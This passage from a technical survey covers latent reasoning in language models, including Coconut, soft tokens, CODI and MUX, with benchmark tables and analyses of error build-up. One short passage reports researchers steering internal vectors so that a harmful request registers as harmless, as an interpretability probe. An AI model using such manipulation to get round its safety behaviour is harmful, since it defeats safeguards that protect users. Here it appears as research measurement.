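They also compared continuous reasoning with running a text model many times. If a model samples K tokens at each step and passes on their average, the expected squared error of its estimated answer probabilities is at most 2 − 1/K times that of K separate text chains. The proof of this bound assumes that the reasoning paths combined in the average never affect one another. Under that assumption, the average result is the same in both media, so the continuous model avoids repeated runs but can't find an answer that text would never sample. A computer can also run K text chains in parallel, which takes more computation but little extra time.

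### How many alternatives a vector can keep apart

Gozeten and colleagues derive a minimum width for a vector that blends B alternatives out of v candidates. If each embedding has a length of at most 1, and a decoder has to identify all B despite any error of size δ, the width d must satisfy

d ≥ B × log(v/B) / log(2/δ).

The proof works by placing a ball of radius δ around every possible blend and calculating how many balls fit in the available space. With 100,000 candidates, 8 alternatives and an error of 0.1, the vector width must be at least 26. Language models use vectors of several thousand numbers, so this bound hardly restricts them.

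The size of the errors can matter more than the width of the vector. In an equal average of B embeddings, replacing one moves the average by at most 2/B. Two blends must be more than 0.2 apart to be told apart despite errors of 0.1, so B must be below 10 however wide the vector is. Rescaling the blend to length 1, as Zhu and colleagues do, raises the limit to about 50 for perpendicular embeddings. These limits assume the worst possible error. A random error of the same size does much less damage in a wide vector because it spreads over thousands of dimensions.

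Gozeten and colleagues also trained small models on the task with plus and minus signs, using four numbers, which makes 16 possible paths. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Paths blended in training | Width 16 | Width 24 | Width 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in text) | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

In models with a width of 16, blending all the paths worked no better than following one, but wider models gained a lot from blending. Some of that gain may come from richer training, because the blended versions learned from several paths per problem, while the text version learned from only one.

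Small models trained for the purpose can learn solutions that resemble the constructed ones. When Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model on graph questions, its vectors were closest to reachable nodes, though it favored those on the correct path instead of weighting all of them equally. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains mathematically why training a simplified model leads to such blends of nodes. The evidence from pretrained language models is less favorable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that these models rarely needed their latent steps on similar questions.

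### How errors build up

If a model tracks a whole number for 100 steps, and each step adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors partly cancel out and the typical drift is 0.1 × √100 = 1.0. Rounding the result at the end then gives the right number only 38 percent of the time.

Now suppose the model rounds to the nearest whole number after every step. It then goes wrong only if a single error is larger than 0.5, which is five standard deviations. The chance of this happening in 100 steps is about 0.006 percent. Rounding protects much less when the errors are larger. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.2, the model rounds wrongly at least once in 71 percent of chains.

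This example assumes that a step neither shrinks nor magnifies earlier errors. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give a more general formula. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds noise of standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, the expected squared error after M steps is

dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²).

As L approaches 1, the fraction approaches M, which gives the drift of 1.0 in the example. With L = 0.9, the drift levels off at about 0.23, and with L = 1.1 it reaches about 3,000. Zou and colleagues define L as the most a step can magnify an error. Under that definition, the formula gives only an upper limit on drift, so it doesn't prove that latent reasoning must lose precision. Zhu and colleagues' construction avoids this buildup of errors because its threshold removes small unwanted weights at every step.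 This is a form of rounding that doesn't require the model to choose a single word.

Zou and colleagues also prove that text is immune to errors too small to change which token the model chooses. This follows almost directly from how they define such errors, and the proof doesn't establish how often larger errors occur. They explain the immunity by saying that choosing a token resets the model's state, but in a real transformer the reset is only partial because the key-value cache can preserve errors from earlier hidden states.

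Text has a different weakness, because the model can commit to a wrong token. If the chance of this is 1 percent at each step, only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent of 100-step chains are free of error. Nothing marks the token as wrong, so it affects the next step as much as a correct one would. If the model can notice and correct nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 percent and about 90 percent of chains end with no uncorrected error. Correcting errors takes extra computation. When Altabaa and colleagues trained looped models to correct corrupted values, the repeated block needed more layers, probably because the model has to find and fix an old error before doing the next calculation.

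A vector can avoid some wrong commitments by keeping several options open, but when their scores are close, an error can more easily change which one leads. Zou and colleagues show that if the leading token has probability p, its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least log(p / (1 − p)). The guaranteed margin is 4.6 when p is 0.99, but only 0.4 when p is 0.6.

They tested the error argument by adding noise to small GPT-2 models that solved grade-school math problems. When the models used six latent steps, accuracy began to fall at the lowest noise levels. When they reasoned in text, accuracy held steady up to a threshold and then dropped sharply, much as the rounding example predicts. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama-3.2-1B, in which a model that wrote some of its steps as tokens withstood noise better than a fully latent one. In a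 separate analysis of a Qwen model trained the same way, numbers made up a much larger share of the written tokens than in an ordinary chain of thought. This fits the idea that discrete symbols help most with values that must be exact.

Added noise is an imperfect substitute for a model's own errors. Those errors may not be independent, and if they all pointed the same way, the drift in the example would be 10 instead of 1. Zou and colleagues' test may also have favored text, because they added noise to the text model just before its output, which probably kept the noise out of the cache.

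Noise did much less harm on ProsQA, a set of logic questions that require finding a path through a graph. Zou and colleagues conclude that exploratory tasks tolerate imprecise vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results suggest a simpler explanation. They found that latent models gave nearly the same answers on ProsQA without the latent steps, so noise in those steps would have had little effect.

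## Coconut: feeding hidden states back in place of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. The method trains an existing language model to replace its written reasoning with hidden states. It did better than written reasoning on one kind of problem and worse on another, and much of the later research is about whether the hidden states caused the gains.

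### From written steps to continuous thoughts

A Coconut model switches between a language mode and a latent mode. A marker after the question opens latent mode, and the model then feeds its last hidden state back as the next input a fixed number of times. A second marker closes latent mode, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Hao and colleagues also tried using a classifier to decide when to stop, and it worked about as well as a fixed number of steps.

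No training data exist for the correct vectors, so training starts with written steps and removes them gradually. In one arithmetic problem, John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it again at 4 inches. Each cut costs $100, and the question is what he pays per year. With two thoughts in place of each step, the training stages are:

| Stage | Thoughts | Steps still in writing |
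|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 4 | 6 | None, only the answer |

At every stage, the loss covers only the text that remains, so the thoughts don't have to reproduce the steps they replace. They only have to help the model predict the text that follows. Gradients flow back through the whole chain of thoughts. Training is hard to parallelize because the model has to run once for each thought, in order, and then once more for the text.

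### Worse at arithmetic, better at planning

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on three sets of problems. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA test logic with invented categories. For example, if Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, is Tom a lempus or a scrompus? ProsQA has more wrong paths. Its questions average 36 links, and the shortest correct path uses about four.

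The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of generated tokens in parentheses for the two main methods. Coconut's counts include its six thoughts.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
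| Same curriculum, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Coconut scored 8.8 points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, 1.0 point higher on ProntoQA and 19.5 points higher on ProsQA. It took about a third of the time on GSM8K and ProsQA, and about an eighth on ProntoQA.

Two of the controls went through the same training stages without continuous thoughts. One simply removed the steps, and the other inserted learned pause tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in but don't feed the top layer's result back to the bottom. On ProsQA, these controls matched or nearly matched Coconut, so 18 to 19 of the 19.5 points came from the curriculum. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts added 10 to 12.5 points over the controls. Without the curriculum, continuous thoughts added nothing on any of the three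 tests.

The text baseline on ProsQA was also weak, barely better than answering directly. The text model often chose a wrong step early, then made up a link that wasn't in the question or ended at an irrelevant category. Larger models have much less trouble with this. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured Coconut's lead over text on ProsQA at 13.7 points with GPT-2 but only 1.7 points with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, where text reasoning reached 98.3 percent accuracy.

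### The evidence for breadth-first search

Hao and colleagues explained the ProsQA result by suggesting that Coconut performs something like breadth-first search, exploring several branches at once. Zhu and colleagues later proved that a vector can do this in principle. The evidence that Coconut searches this way came from ending latent mode early and checking which category the model would write next.

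In a question about someone called Alex, four categories could come next. After one thought, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch, so the top category after the first thought had not determined the model's path. Across the test set, the model spread its probability over several candidates after the first thought and concentrated it more after the second.

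Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a model trained with pause tokens, which feeds no hidden state back. When they changed Coconut's curriculum by drawing 30 percent of the training examples from other stages, the pattern reversed, even though the model still fed back its hidden states. The pattern therefore seems to come from the curriculum.

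Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the hidden states of a fine-tuned Coconut model and found no sign of a step-by-step search. The final answer already had the highest probability at the first step and kept it throughout. In the text model, the correct next category was the most probable at first, and the final answer became the most probable only at the end. They conclude that the Coconut model finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it through its thoughts.

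Results differed for small models that had never learned ordinary language. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch on a symbolic version of ProsQA. The thoughts assigned probability to several possible next nodes, and removing them cut accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. The training method may exaggerate this drop. The model learns to output the first node after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so without thoughts it may output an early node instead of the answer. Accuracy also depended heavily on width. At about 15 million parameters, a model with 2 layers and vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0 percent, while one with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4 percent. Networks can evidently learn to search in vectors, but fine-tuning a pretrained model on the same kind of problem did not produce this behavior.

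### Removing and swapping the thoughts

A more direct test is to remove the thoughts from a trained model and see whether it still answers correctly. Aswal and colleagues did this with four versions of GPT-2. The table shows accuracy in percent for the three trained on Coconut's curriculum or the disturbed version of it.

| Training | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
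|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

The standard Coconut model didn't need its continuous thoughts on ProsQA. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same in four fine-tuned models, which lost at most one point without them. This finding agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results.

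On GSM8K, the model depended on its continuous thoughts, but the 28-point drop overstates how much they helped. A model trained to rely on such thoughts can fail without them even if another model could have learned to solve the same problems without using them. The pause-token model is a fairer comparison, and Coconut beat it by about 9 points, close to the 10-point gap in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

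The model with the disturbed curriculum did better on GSM8K without its thoughts, probably because it was trained on written steps throughout and so wrote out its reasoning when it had no thoughts to use. Its score of 39.1 percent is close to the 41.9 percent of a model trained only on written reasoning.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latent thoughts between questions in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a control, they swapped written reasoning in the same way. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the swap.

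| Model | Written reasoning | Continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 |

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues altered the models' internal vectors just enough for a harmful request to register as harmless. Altering the vectors for the written reasoning changed the response in 12 to 58 percent of cases, but altering those for the thoughts changed it in at most 10 percent. They conclude that the thoughts are placeholders and that the model does its reasoning elsewhere.

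That conclusion is too broad for this evidence. The researchers trained the models on ProntoQA, which GPT-2 could solve without thoughts, and then tested them on exam questions, for which the models had never learned to encode anything in their thoughts. The control with written reasoning is also hard to interpret, because reasoning copied from another question may state a wrong answer. The resulting drop in performance shows that the model follows the reasoning it is given, but not how much its own reasoning helped.

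Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained a model on questions where the correct answer was option C three quarters of the time. On a balanced test, about 70 percent of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30 percent after training on balanced data. They didn't train a text model on the same biased questions, so we can't conclude from this result that continuous thoughts make shortcuts more likely than words do.

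In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one thought at a time with zeros, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. On GSM8K, this changed 10 to 20 percent of final answers, or more, for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10 percent. Replacing thoughts in the middle of the chain often had the largest effect.

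As a control, they also changed steps in written reasoning. This mainly affected the next step, whereas changing an early thought often affected the last thought directly. They conclude that the thoughts contribute to the answer, but unequally and not as a simple chain. However, the model never receives a vector of zeros in normal use, so some answers may have changed because the input was strange and not because information was missing.

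### Chess before and after reinforcement learning

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, compared zeros with milder replacements. The study fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions, each with a best move and an explanation in five sections. A Coconut curriculum replaced the first two sections with four thoughts. Replacing a third section cut the share of legal moves from 48 to 19 percent, so Kshirsagar returned to the four-thought version and trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded legal moves and, among those, good ones.

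This raised the share of legal moves to 61 percent, compared with 52 percent for a model trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning only. Both models picked the chess engine's preferred move only about 10 percent of the time, roughly the same rate as choosing legal moves at random.

Kshirsagar then replaced the thoughts in five ways, before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of legal moves in 100 positions. The model scored 58 percent in this run, not 61, because of small numerical differences between runs.

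| Content of the four thought positions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| The same average thought for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of matching size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The average thought contains no information about the board, yet it worked as well as the real ones. The real thoughts were almost identical from board to board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Kshirsagar concludes that the gain is in the model's weights and that the model doesn't use its thoughts as a scratchpad before or after reinforcement learning. The collapse with zeros also suggests that tests like Li and colleagues' can exaggerate how much the content of a thought matters.

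The model still wrote three of the five sections after its thoughts, so any reasoning about the position could have happened in those sections. The experiment can't show what thoughts would do if they had to replace all the words. The comparison with written reasoning is also uncertain because it comes from one training run per model, and a difference of 9 points on 100 positions is only about 1.3 standard errors. The two models also had different starting points and amounts of reinforcement learning.

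The result may not apply to mathematics either. Kshirsagar cites a similar test of Switch, a latent reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B, on math problems it had solved with the help of latent steps. Substituting random vectors of matching size lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, and skipping the latent steps lowered it by 19. Accuracy on these problems started at 100 percent and could only fall, so part of the drop may be chance. But the drop is consistent with the GSM8K results, where the thoughts did help.

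### Teaching the thoughts what to contain

Coconut's latent thoughts are trained only through the text that follows them. CODI (Shen et al., 2025) adds a teacher that solves the same problem in written steps. Training pulls the latent model's hidden state toward the teacher's at the point where the answer appears. This guides the chain as a whole but doesn't specify what each thought should contain. SIM-CoT, a later method, specifies this by training an extra decoder to write out each step from the corresponding thought.

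Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, dispense with the decoder. They turn each written step into a weighted blend of its tokens, and train the matching thought so that the model's output layer converts it into that blend. Earlier tokens get more weight, so the blend also preserves their order. With each weight 0.9 times the one before, the step "5 + 3 = 8" becomes

0.244 × "5" + 0.220 × "+" + 0.198 × "3" + 0.178 × "=" + 0.160 × "8".

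If a token appears twice, its weights add up. In "3 + 3 = 6", the token "3" has a total weight of 0.442, which only the first and third positions together produce. With equal weights, the blend would show which tokens the step contains but not their order. These blends are only training targets. When the model solves a problem, it feeds back the hidden state itself, as Coconut does.

The next table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K. The text model and the latent models learned from the same kind of worked solutions, written as short equations.

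| Base model | Answer only | Coconut | CODI | SIM-CoT | MUX | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 34.1 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 45.3 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | – | 60.8 | 62.3 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | – | 61.1 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 71.7 |

MUX was the highest-scoring latent method in all 32 comparisons, which included three arithmetic tests besides GSM8K and a second set of training solutions. It beat written reasoning in 15 of them. With the 8B model, the largest that Suleymanzade and colleagues tried, MUX scored 3.6 points below written reasoning on GSM8K but higher on the other three tests, including by 7 points on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Each result for the two larger models comes from a single training run. MUX used six thoughts per problem for the scores in the table, while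 the written solutions had about 2.4 times as many tokens.

The gain comes from giving the thoughts training targets, not just from the extra passes through the network. When Suleymanzade and colleagues varied how many of the six thoughts had a target, accuracy rose from 32.7 percent with none to 48.2 percent with all six, although the model ran the same number of steps each time. Weighting the tokens by their order mattered less. The 1B model's accuracy was 54.2 percent with equal weights and 57.2 percent with decreasing weights.

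MUX also outscored Coconut and text on two search tasks. On Gozeten and colleagues' task of choosing plus and minus signs, it scored 99.6 percent, compared with 92.8 for Coconut and 84.6 for text. On a version of the Game of 24 where the model must decide whether a row of cards can make 24, MUX scored 88.7 percent, Coconut 78.6 and text 84.3. The number of thoughts equaled the number of decisions in each problem, and a single thought's target could include every total reachable at that point.

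### Equal data, curriculum and compute

CODI helps separate the effect of continuous thoughts from that of the curriculum, because it uses continuous thoughts but never removes written steps in stages. In Aswal and colleagues' tests on ProsQA, CODI scored 80.0 percent, about the same as written reasoning at 79.0 percent, and removing its thoughts made no difference. The model with the curriculum but no continuous thoughts scored 95.4 percent. Coconut's best-known advantage over written reasoning therefore has little to do with continuous thoughts. The curriculum may help because the model must look ahead to predict later steps without seeing the earlier ones, whereas a model trained on written steps can learn to copy one link at a time.

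The continuous thoughts do contribute on arithmetic. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.8 to 25.6 percent when Aswal and colleagues removed them, and Coconut beat the pause-token control in both experiments that included that control. Continuous thoughts add serial depth, while pause tokens add parallel computation, so the theory predicts a benefit on this kind of problem. But written steps also add serial depth, and when the training solutions were written as equations, text still beat the best latent method on GSM8K for every base model except GPT-2. When the solutions were written in ordinary sentences, a version of MUX that refines 24 thoughts in parallel also beat text on the 1B Llama model, by 57.2 to 53.2 percent.

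At equal compute, continuous thoughts outperform text only when the budget is small. Text models that Hao and colleagues trained to skip some written steps lost accuracy quickly, while models that replaced the same steps with continuous thoughts lost much less. But adding more thoughts soon stops helping. When Hao and colleagues went from two to three thoughts per written step, training became unstable and accuracy fell slightly. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) increased the total number of thoughts from 6 to 21, and Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31 and 34 percent while its speed advantage shrank from 3.1 times to 1.4 times.

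Coconut's benefit also shrank in larger models. On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues found that it beat answering directly by 5.7 points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but by only 1.4 points in one with 8 billion. They suggest that extensive training on language makes it harder for a model to switch to reasoning in vectors. MUX's gains at the same sizes were much larger, so the training signal was probably a bigger obstacle than model size. These latent models still learn from written solutions, in which someone has already put the reasoning into words.

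The text baselines were also modest. They learned to imitate short solutions, about 25 tokens long on GSM8K, whereas current reasoning models develop long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. The longest sequential chain in any of these experiments had 21 thoughts, while current models can write thousands of tokens on a hard problem.

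## Soft tokens: reasoning with weighted mixtures of words

Coconut needs training because an ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input. Soft tokens keep the input closer to what the model already knows. At each reasoning step, the model computes its usual probabilities for the next token. The software then averages the candidates' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, and feeds the average back instead of drawing one token:

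input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pᵥeᵥ.

Suppose the candidates are "add", "multiply" and "divide", with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the soft token is (0.3, 0.3), which matches no word. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the soft token is (0.97, 0.01), almost the same as "add". Models are nearly certain of most tokens they write, so most soft tokens are close to ordinary ones. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average entropy of about a quarter of a bit in the mixing weights of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

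### Two methods that need no training

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses soft tokens for the reasoning and ordinary tokens for the answer. The models were not trained on such blends, and long chains of them tend to end in repetition, so a rule called Cold Stop ends the reasoning once the model's predictions have been very confident for a set number of steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four math and science tests and three coding tests, with the change in tokens per correct solution.

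| Model | Math and science: text | Soft | Tokens | Coding: text | Soft | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 | 86.3 | −11.6% | 85.7 | 86.2 | −16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3 | 83.0 | −22.4% | 83.2 | 84.1 | −19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3 | 82.4 | −17.9% | 83.1 | 83.8 | −16.3% |

Cold Stop may explain these gains better than the soft tokens do. With soft tokens but no Cold Stop, QwQ-32B scored 73.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and 57.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It scored higher with written reasoning, at 76.9 and 62.0 percent. Adding Cold Stop raised the soft-token scores to 83.3 and 62.7 percent, but written reasoning was tested without such a rule. Zhang and colleagues also reported the best result from 16 combinations of the rule's two settings.

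Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, proposed Mixture of Inputs, which still draws a token at every step but feeds back a blend of that token and the full distribution. The weight of token i is

wᵢ = (H × pᵢ + (β + 1 − H) × yᵢ) / (β + 1),

where yᵢ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the others, β is a setting, and H is the entropy of the distribution divided by its largest possible value. For the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a vocabulary of 100,000, H is only 0.09. If the model draws "multiply" and β is 1, the blend is 97 percent "multiply", 2 percent "add" and 1 percent "divide". So even when the model is quite unsure, this method changes the input only slightly.

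The next table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME problems, the Count Down number puzzle, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and LiveCodeBench. The plain mixture is a soft token without Cold Stop.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Plain mixture | Mixture of Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.9 | 61.0 | 74.2 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 53.1 | 47.0 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
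| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.3 | 47.9 | 60.3 |

Mixture of Inputs gained 1.8 points on average and slowed generation by about 4 percent. On AIME and Count Down, Zhuang and colleagues chose the best of 72 settings for Mixture of Inputs but the best of only 12 for ordinary tokens, which gave their method an advantage. On the other two tests, where they fixed the settings in advance, the average gain was 1.3 points.

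### One line of reasoning at a time

Zhang and colleagues argue that soft tokens let a model explore many reasoning paths at once. The exact probability of an answer is a sum over every token t the model might write next, and then over every token after that. They approximate each sum with a single run on the average token:

Σ p(t) × P(answer | t) ≈ P(answer | Σ p(t) × t).

This works only if the network responds to a blend of inputs with the same blend of outputs, and several experiments suggest that pretrained models don't.

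Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, compared QwQ-32B's predictions after a soft token with its predictions after each of the two leading candidates alone. Over nearly a million steps, the soft token usually led to almost the same prediction as the top candidate and a very different one from the second. Much of this is expected because most steps have only one serious candidate, so they also tested steps where the two candidates led to different predictions, with weights set to 0.6 and 0.4. The first few layers showed traces of both candidates, but the first candidate dominated in later layers.

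Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that replacing a soft token with its top candidate barely changed the hidden states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in QwQ-32B. Where the model was uncertain, the top candidates were often prepositions or punctuation marks, and choosing between those has little to do with exploring different solutions.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, tested blends in which no word had an overwhelming share of the weight. One blend gave 50 percent of the weight to the name of something red, such as blood, and 25 percent each to the names of something green and something blue. A model that preserved these proportions would answer "red" with a probability of 50 percent when asked for the blend's color, but the actual probability was 99.5 percent.

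To find out whether training causes this collapse, Backour compared pretrained models with untrained networks of the same design. Scores ranged from 0, where the network switches abruptly from one word to the other, to 1, where it preserves a blend perfectly. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.63, against 0.82 for its untrained copies. The largest, with 27 billion, scored 0.13, against 0.61. The architecture causes some of the collapse, but training makes it much worse, and larger models preserve blends less well.

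Even if the layers preserved blends perfectly, feeding them back would not. Backour shows this for two candidates, A and B. Let u be A's weight minus B's. If neither candidate has an overall advantage, one step turns u into

tanh(L × u / 2),

where L measures how strongly A and B disagree about what comes next. With L = 4, a 60–40 blend becomes 69–31 after one step, 82–18 after two and 93–7 after three. With L = 1, it becomes 55–45, then 52–48, and approaches an even split. A 40–60 blend approaches the same split, so the model loses track of which candidate was ahead. The boundary between the two outcomes is L = 2, and in the two models tested, L was mostly above it.

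These findings concern models that were trained only on ordinary tokens. Small models trained from scratch on graph problems did keep several options in one vector. Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning alone could give a pretrained model this ability, because it mostly strengthens behavior the model already produces.

Reasoning in soft tokens resembles greedy decoding if the top candidate dominates every step. To restore variety, Wu and colleagues added noise to the weights with the Gumbel-softmax method before blending the embeddings. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight tests.

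| Model | Ordinary sampling | Plain soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Adding noise to soft tokens raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points, mostly by restoring the randomness that plain soft tokens had removed. Soft tokens with noise beat ordinary sampling by about 1 point or less.

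### Drift and a discrete anchor

Feeding blends back again and again can also carry the model's inputs away from anything it saw in training, which researchers call drift. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoTS*, limit it by giving the drawn token at least half the weight. If E(y) is the drawn token's embedding and s is the soft token, the next input is

(1 − α) × E(y) + α × s, with α = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂),

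where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. Since p₂ can't exceed p₁, α can't exceed one half. In the example with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, α is 0.375. If the model draws "add", the blend is 81 percent "add", 11 percent "multiply" and 8 percent "divide". When the model is 98 percent sure, α falls to 0.01.

The next table gives average accuracy in percent on six math and science tests.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Soft Thinking | CoTS |
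|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.8 | 73.9 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.3 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.9 | 70.2 | 86.8 |

When Yu and colleagues removed the cap, so that the soft token could receive all the weight, the 9B model's average fell to 78.5 percent. This supports the anchor, but the evidence is weaker than the averages make it look. Three of the six tests are AIME sets of 30 problems each, and CoTS's nine additional correct answers on those sets account for 5.0 points of its 5.2-point lead over ordinary sampling with this model. The main results also come from a single random seed. On Gemma, three further seeds gave similar AIME scores for CoTS, between 81 and 83 percent, compared with 76 percent for one run of ordinary sampling.

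It is also unclear whether drift causes wrong answers. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) measured how far a trained model's latent vectors were from the matching token embeddings. The distances were similar for correct and incorrect solutions, though the analysis couldn't rule out an association.

### What reinforcement learning gets from sampling

Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the choices in the successful ones more probable. Drawing tokens at random makes the attempts differ and gives each choice a probability. The preceding text fully determines a plain soft token, so 32 attempts would all contain the same reasoning, and the model makes no random choice whose probability training could raise. Gradients could instead flow back through the whole chain, but the resources this requires limited Coconut to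 about six thoughts.

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solved both problems by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each soft token h. The log probability of the noisy result h̃ is then

−‖h̃ − h‖² / 2σ² + a constant.

Suppose the soft token is (0.3, 0.3), σ is 0.2 and the noisy version is (0.4, 0.2). The squared distance is 0.02, so the log probability is −0.25 plus the constant. If the final answer is right, training moves the model's soft token toward (0.4, 0.2), which raises the log probability. The method adds little computation. Butt and colleagues trained chains of up to 512 soft tokens without written solutions to imitate.

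They also trained a "fuzzy" version, in which nearly all the weight goes to the top token before the noise is added. They then tested every model with ordinary, fuzzy and soft reasoning. Ordinary tokens generally worked best, even for models trained on soft ones.

They measured pass@1, the accuracy of single attempts, and pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. The two scores can differ greatly. A model that always solves half the problems and never the rest scores 50 percent on both, while one that solves each problem a fifth of the time scores 20 percent on pass@1 and 99.9 percent on pass@32.

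The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Every model reasoned in ordinary tokens during the test. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in one greedy attempt, then the percentage solved in at least one of 32 sampled attempts.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Fuzzy tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
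| Qwen 3B, MATH | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |

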